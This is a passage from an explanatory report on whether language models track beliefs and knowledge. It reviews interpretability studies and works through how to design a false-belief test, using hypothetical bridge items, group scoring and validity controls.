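In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no comparable mechanism in the model.

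### When the verb does drive the answer

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found evidence that models follow a word cue. They gave 17 open models the same type of story as in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. As in that paper, the word "thinks" raised accuracy when the character had missed the move and lowered it when the character had watched. They used steering to isolate a "think" vector, a pattern of activations that they identify as the cause of the effect. In OLMo 2, the effect appeared during initial training on ordinary text, before any training to follow instructions.

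This is compatible with the evidence for belief tracking. A model may keep a record of what David saw and also have learned to associate "thinks" with mistaken beliefs, and both could affect its answer. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also caution that the effect of the verb doesn't imply that the models lack a genuine ability to reason about beliefs.

Some components could also have a simpler role than their names suggest. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments on language models. In one text, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it was in New Jersey. In the small model Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head lowered accuracy on what such characters believe from 86% to 34%. Switching off three others lowered accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% but raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%.

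Wang and colleagues call these "belief heads", but the three heads may be what stops the model from copying the place named in the text. Without them, the model's scores were close to the 100% on beliefs and 0% on facts that it would get by simply repeating that place. The first head could be doing the copying, but then accuracy on the facts should have risen without that head, and it was still only 71%.

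### Attention to a false claim

These studies mostly examine how models succeed. Nguyen and Salim instead looked inside models for the cause of a failure, the refusal to confirm a user's false belief. They attribute this refusal to task confusion. An attention head spreads its attention over the earlier words, with weights that add up to 1. Nguyen and Salim measured how much of the attention from the end of the prompt went to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers.

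When the claim was false, attention to it was higher before wrong answers than before right ones in all ten models. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the claim's share of attention was 7.1% before wrong answers and 3.8% before right ones. The difference was significant in all the models except Llama 3.2 3B, and the result was the same after the researchers controlled for claim length.

This fits the idea that the models were checking the claim, but some other feature of certain claims could both attract attention and cause errors. Nguyen and Salim therefore reduced each model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. They used 50 questions to choose how much to reduce it for each model, then tested that setting on other questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting multiplied the attention weight on each word of the claim by about 0.14 before the model rescaled the weights to add up to 1.

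Llama 3.1 8B then confirmed 71% of false beliefs, up from 59%. A general tendency to say "yes" could have caused this, so the researchers also asked the model whether the false claims were true, for which the correct answer is "no". Accuracy on that question fell only from 83% to 80%, so a bias towards "yes" can explain at most a small part of the gain.

The other models showed small, mixed or no effects. Accuracy on true and false beliefs combined rose from 63.2% to 64.1% in Qwen 3.5 9B and fell from 40.1% to 37.7% in Llama 3.2 3B. In the remaining seven models, it changed by at most about one point. Five of those started at 87% or higher and had little room to improve, but Qwen 3.5 4B and 35B-A3B started at 58% and 65%.

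Fact-checking may still cause these models' errors, even though the intervention didn't help them. The intervention weakened only the direct route from the claim to the answer, so information about the claim could still reach the answer through other words in the prompt. Telling the models not to check facts had worked far more widely, so that behavioral experiment remains the stronger evidence for task confusion.

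### When does an internal state count as a belief?

Researchers often call what they find a "belief representation". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for using that term, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it stays the same when a sentence is reworded and reverses when the sentence is negated.
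- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one would on a belief, to produce its output.

High accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects whether a model takes a statement to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that other researchers had trained for this purpose. The probes did well on statements like "Paris is the capital of France", but when the pair added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth only in sentences without "not".

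The conditions concern what a model itself takes to be true, but they can be adapted to what it represents a character as believing. Accuracy then means matching the character's belief instead of the facts. Coherence needs some care, because a character can hold contradictory beliefs, but rewording a statement about Noor's milk still shouldn't change the result. Zhu and colleagues' findings on Noor and similar characters meet the adapted conditions only in part:

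| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Over 80% in the best attention heads |
| Coherence | Doubtful, since irrelevant changes to a prompt can alter representations of this kind |
| Uniformity | Some transfer between three tasks, all from one benchmark |
| Use | The combined direction changed answers, but the one for the character's belief alone did not |

"Information about a character's belief" is therefore a safer description than "a representation of the belief". There is stronger evidence that the model uses Steele and colleagues' component for choosing between belief and reality, since removing it eliminated correct answers. But the component doesn't contain a belief that could be accurate or inaccurate, so the conditions don't apply to it directly.

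### What answers alone can't show

On KaBLE, a program that matches the question to the statement gets the same score as a model that keeps track of what the user believes. An intervention can distinguish such methods if they would give different answers after the same change. The switch from "coffee" to "beer" is the clearest example, because a rule linking "believe" to an answer gives no reason to expect it.

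A mechanism that explains a model's right answers may not operate when the model fails. Prakash and colleagues left out the items their model got wrong, and Steele and colleagues studied models that could already do the task. Neither result explains why GPT-4 failed the transparent-container tests, and outside researchers can't inspect its internals to find out. In open models, researchers could study failures on KaBLE through the component that selects between belief and reality. If task confusion causes those failures, patching that component should correct the answers, but Steele and colleagues did not test this.

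## Designing a test that separates the explanations

Most people who evaluate a language model can't change its activations, so they must rely on its answers. If two explanations predict the same answer to every question on a test, the score can't show which one is right. A designer should therefore work out what each explanation predicts before choosing the questions.

### Four strategies and eight passages

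Suppose a test is about the Orvane Bridge. The bridge doesn't exist, so a model can't remember any facts about it, as with Basmov and colleagues' Zogloxians. Each passage comes with a verification question, "Is the bridge closed?", and a confirmation question, "Does Ann believe that the bridge is closed?" The designer asks them in separate conversations, and the model can answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell".

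A model might answer in any of these ways:

- It says "yes" to everything.
- It follows a verb rule. Asked about the bridge, it says "yes" if the passage contains "know" and "can't tell" otherwise. Asked about Ann, it says "yes" if the passage contains "know", "believe" or "think", and "can't tell" otherwise.
- It goes by the truth of the claim. It works out from the passage whether the bridge is closed and gives that answer to both questions, which is a form of task confusion.
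- It follows the whole passage and the question.

This verb rule is stronger than the two-line program that solved the original bridge items, because its answer also depends on the question. The two-line program would output "can't tell" whenever Ann "believes" something, even if the question was whether she believes it, so ruling it out would prove little.

In the table, each cell gives the answer about the bridge and then the answer about Ann. Wrong answers are in bold.

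| Passage | Whole passage | Always "yes" | Verb rule | Truth of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann knows that the bridge is closed. | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Ann believes that the bridge is closed. | can't tell / yes | **yes** / yes | can't tell / yes | can't tell / **can't tell** |
| Ann does not know that the bridge is closed. She thinks it is open. | yes / no | yes / **yes** | yes / **yes** | yes / **yes** |
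| Ann does not know whether the bridge is closed, and she has no opinion. | can't tell / no | **yes** / **yes** | **yes** / **yes** | can't tell / **can't tell** |
| Ann thinks she knows that the bridge is closed. | can't tell / yes | **yes** / yes | **yes** / yes | can't tell / **can't tell** |
| Ann believes, correctly, that the bridge is closed. | yes / yes | yes / yes | **can't tell** / yes | yes / yes |
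| Ann believes, wrongly, that the bridge is closed. | no / yes | **yes** / yes | **can't tell** / yes | no / **no** |
| Ann has just watched a guard close the bridge. | yes / yes | yes / yes | **can't tell** / **can't tell** | yes / yes |
| Right answers out of 16 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

### Which questions separate the strategies

The verb rule would get a perfect score on a test with only the first two passages, but it fails on the later ones. "Does not know whether" contains "know" but leaves the state of the bridge open. "Believes, correctly" tells the reader the state of the bridge, even though the verb is "believes". The passage about the guard shows what Ann knows without using any attitude verb, so the rule does not apply.

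All four strategies answer four of the 16 questions correctly, so those questions can't separate them. These questions are the two after "knows that", the one about the bridge after "does not know that", and the one about Ann after "believes, correctly". They can still help detect other strategies, such as always answering "can't tell". The "does not know that" question would also detect a verb rule that reversed its answer after "not".

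Separating all four strategies takes a pair of questions, because a single question has only three possible answers. After "believes, wrongly", each strategy gives a different pair of answers. But when both questions have the same right answer, a model that answers the wrong question still gets full marks.

Even the "believes, wrongly" passage doesn't detect a mixed strategy, in which a model answers the first question by working out whether the bridge is closed and always answers "yes" to the second. This strategy resembles the program that would get a perfect score on KaBLE. On this test, it would get 14 of the 16 questions right, failing only where Ann doesn't hold the belief.

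"Yes" is also the right answer to ten of the 16 questions, which favours a model that tends to agree. A smaller set can avoid this:

| Passage | Is the bridge closed? | Does Ann believe that it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann does not know whether the bridge is closed, and she has no opinion. | can't tell | no |
| Ann believes, wrongly, that the bridge is closed. | no | yes |
| Ben knows that the bridge is closed. Ann has been away all week. | yes | can't tell |

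Each answer is now right once in each column. A program that always gives the same answer, or one fixed answer for each type of question, gets two of the six questions right. The designer can repeat the set with other people and places and build more sets from the remaining passages.

### Single questions and whole groups

A model that guesses at random will get one question in three right. The chance that it gets all six right is (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 729. The designer can report average accuracy, or give credit only for a completely correct group, as with contrast sets. The two scores can look very different:

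| Way of answering the six questions | Average accuracy | Whole groups right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 0.14% |
| Always "yes" | 33% | 0% |
| Verb rule | 33% | 0% |
| Truth of the claim | 50% | 0% |
| Truth for the bridge, "yes" for Ann | 67% | 0% |
| Whole passage, but always wrong on one question | 83% | 0% |
| Whole passage, with random slips on 5% of questions | 95% | 74% |

The mixed strategy's average accuracy is twice that of random guessing, which can look like partial understanding. Group scoring avoids this, but it gives zero both to a model that always says "yes" and to one that struggles with only one question. A report should therefore include both scores and the results for each question.

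Group scores also fall as groups get larger, even if a model's mistakes follow no pattern. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model tested on a reading benchmark got 95.5% of single questions right, but got all five questions right in only 78.7% of groups. If the same number of mistakes were scattered at random, the comparison that Johnson and Marasović suggest, the group score would be 0.955⁵, or 79.4%. The lower group score is therefore not evidence of inconsistency beyond what random mistakes would produce.

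*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) applied group scoring to conversations in which someone leaves and misses part of what the others say. A model got credit only if it correctly answered every type of question about the missed information. GPT-4 had F1 scores of 86 and 90 on the two types of yes-or-no question. Even with step-by-step reasoning, it got credit for only 26.6% of the groups, compared with 87.5% for students.

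Kim and colleagues call isolated successes like these "illusory" theory of mind. The gap between people and GPT-4 is large, but the drop from single questions to groups is weaker evidence that the successes are illusory. Each group required about ten answers, so a model that got 90% of answers right and made mistakes at random would complete only about 35% of the groups. Training can also help a model do well on group scoring. A much smaller model trained on other FANToM conversations completed 53.7% of the groups.

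The scoring rule can matter as much as the size of the group. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, studied tests in which a model matches two images to two captions. Under the usual rule, each correct pairing must score higher than both of the wrong pairings that share its image or caption. GPT-4.1 scored 69.75 under this rule and 91.38 under a second rule, which only requires the two correct pairings to have a higher total than the two wrong ones. But the expected score for random guessing is also higher under the second rule, at 1/2 instead of 1/6.

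### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test score supports a claim about the ability the test is meant to measure. For the bridge test, the claim would be that a high score reflects epistemic competence. The strategy table supports this claim by ruling out other explanations, but only those the designer thought of.

Scores on other tests can provide further evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard conditions. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Models that do well on the bridge test should therefore tend to do well on false-belief stories. If bridge-test scores correlated just as strongly with trivia scores, the test might be measuring general capability instead.

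Many benchmark makers provide little evidence of this kind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

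Almost half of the definitions were of contested concepts, and at least 27% of the benchmarks took some items from whatever source was convenient. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

Test designers can know about a shortcut and still fail to keep it out of a test. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023; later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) gives the Winograd Schema Challenge as an example. One of its questions is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small". Replacing "small" with "large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy.

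The test's creators warned against sentences that a model could solve by association, such as linking "racecar" with "fast". By 2020, models scored over 90%. But models could solve more than 10% of the items by simple association, and they did better than chance even after researchers deleted the trophy and the suitcase from the sentence. A designer should therefore run such checks on a model instead of relying on experts to spot the cues.

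### A checklist of controls

Ivanova gives 14 recommendations, and Bean and colleagues give eight with detailed checklists. For the bridge test, the most relevant controls are:

| Control | What to do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Rival strategies | Write the strategy table before testing any model | Explanations invented to fit the results |
| Balanced answers | Make each option right equally often for each type of question | A habit of giving one answer |
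| Option order | Ask every question with the options in different orders | A preference for one position |
| Paraphrase | Replace "knows that" with "is well aware that" | A rule tied to one word |
| Missing passage | Ask the questions alone, where the right answer is "can't tell" | Clues in the questions |
| Unpublished items | Keep some passages and sentence patterns private | Practice on the test |
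| Human baseline | Give people the same items and instructions | Doubtful gold answers |
| Uncertainty | Calculate the margin of error from groups, not single questions | Differences due to chance |

Option order can skew results even when the wording is sound. In the KaBLE task that Nguyen and Salim used, the standard prompt always listed the right answer first, so a program that picked the first option would score 100%. A test can instead ask a three-option question three times, with each answer once in each position, and give credit only if the model is right every time. This reduces the chance of passing by guessing from 1/3 to 1/27. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) considers asking a five-option question ten times, where a guesser would get every answer right about once in ten million attempts. But repetition can't detect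 a model that follows the verb rule, because the rule gives the same answer in any order.

A human baseline is especially important for "Ann thinks she knows that the bridge is closed". The strict answer to "Is the bridge closed?" is "can't tell", but many people may take the wording as a hint that Ann is wrong and answer "no". If they do, the designer should drop the question or accept both answers.

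Comparisons with people also have to be fair to the models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes a study of nested sentences in which people outperformed language models. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had been given no examples. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

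Private items help only if they differ enough from the public ones. Changing "Orvane" to another name would leave the sentence pattern the same, and a model trained on the pattern would still answer correctly. For the same reason, a thousand items that differ only in the name aren't a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Even with 100 independent groups, a group score of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

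### Can enough rules amount to competence?

A model could pass the bridge test by using a separate rule for each context, such as "does not know whether" or "thinks she knows". If it had a rule for every context, it would answer every question correctly, and it may seem unreasonable to deny that it was competent.

Research on human language gives this objection some support. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that people often rely on learned constructions, which pair a form with a function, instead of general rules. The difference between "forget to" and "forget that" is one example. If human understanding depends on many specific patterns, a model shouldn't fail a test of competence just for using them.

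The main reply is that competence has to extend to new cases. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, a model with a huge table of memorised sums wouldn't be competent at addition, because it couldn't apply the table to a new sum.

Attitude verbs also combine in too many ways for a table to be practical. Fifty expressions, nested three deep, give 50³, or 125,000, combinations, and a table needs an entry for each. The procedure of Nairn and colleagues needs only fifty signatures and a method for combining them. Both consist of rules, but only the procedure can handle a combination its designers never listed. It would still miss much of what context contributes, so it would be only part of epistemic competence.

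A designer can test whether a model reasons about belief and knowledge or follows word cues by leaving whole constructions out of the examples and practice items. "For all Ann knows, the bridge is closed" contains "knows" but doesn't establish that the bridge is closed, while "Ann has yet to find out that the bridge is closed" does. A model relying on a verb list without entries for these phrases would probably get at least one of them wrong.

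The model has probably encountered such phrases in training, even though they are new to the test. An invented verb avoids that problem. The prompt could explain that to "trell" something is to believe it wrongly, then state that Ann trells that the bridge is closed. If asked whether the bridge is closed, the model should answer "no", and if asked whether Ann believes it is closed, "yes". The model could not have learned a rule for "trell" in training, though the definition itself helps it considerably.

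Neural networks can generalize in this way on at least some tasks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers removed a quarter of the possible games from its training data, but 99.98% of its moves were still legal when tested on the full range of games. This result is hard to explain by a stored list of games, but it doesn't show that language models generalize equally well about belief.

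No fixed amount of generalization rules out a shortcut, though. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of Maha, who drives to her children's school from a new starting point. She may have used a map, tried every route, or followed a rule such as "take every right turn" that happens to work in her town. A trip in another town could show that she relied on that rule, but a more elaborate rule might work in both towns.

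The bridge test has the same limitation. If a model answers correctly across forty constructions, ten of them new to the test, the result supports a claim only about that range of wording. Someone who only needs correct answers within that range may not care whether the model uses a general method or a long list of rules. The difference matters when users write constructions the designer didn't include.

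Failure on new wording isn't conclusive either. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes networks that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. The networks developed a general method before memorised answers stopped interfering with their performance on new sums. Similarly, a language model might have a general way of working out what Ann believes, but sometimes give an answer it has learned to associate with "knows".
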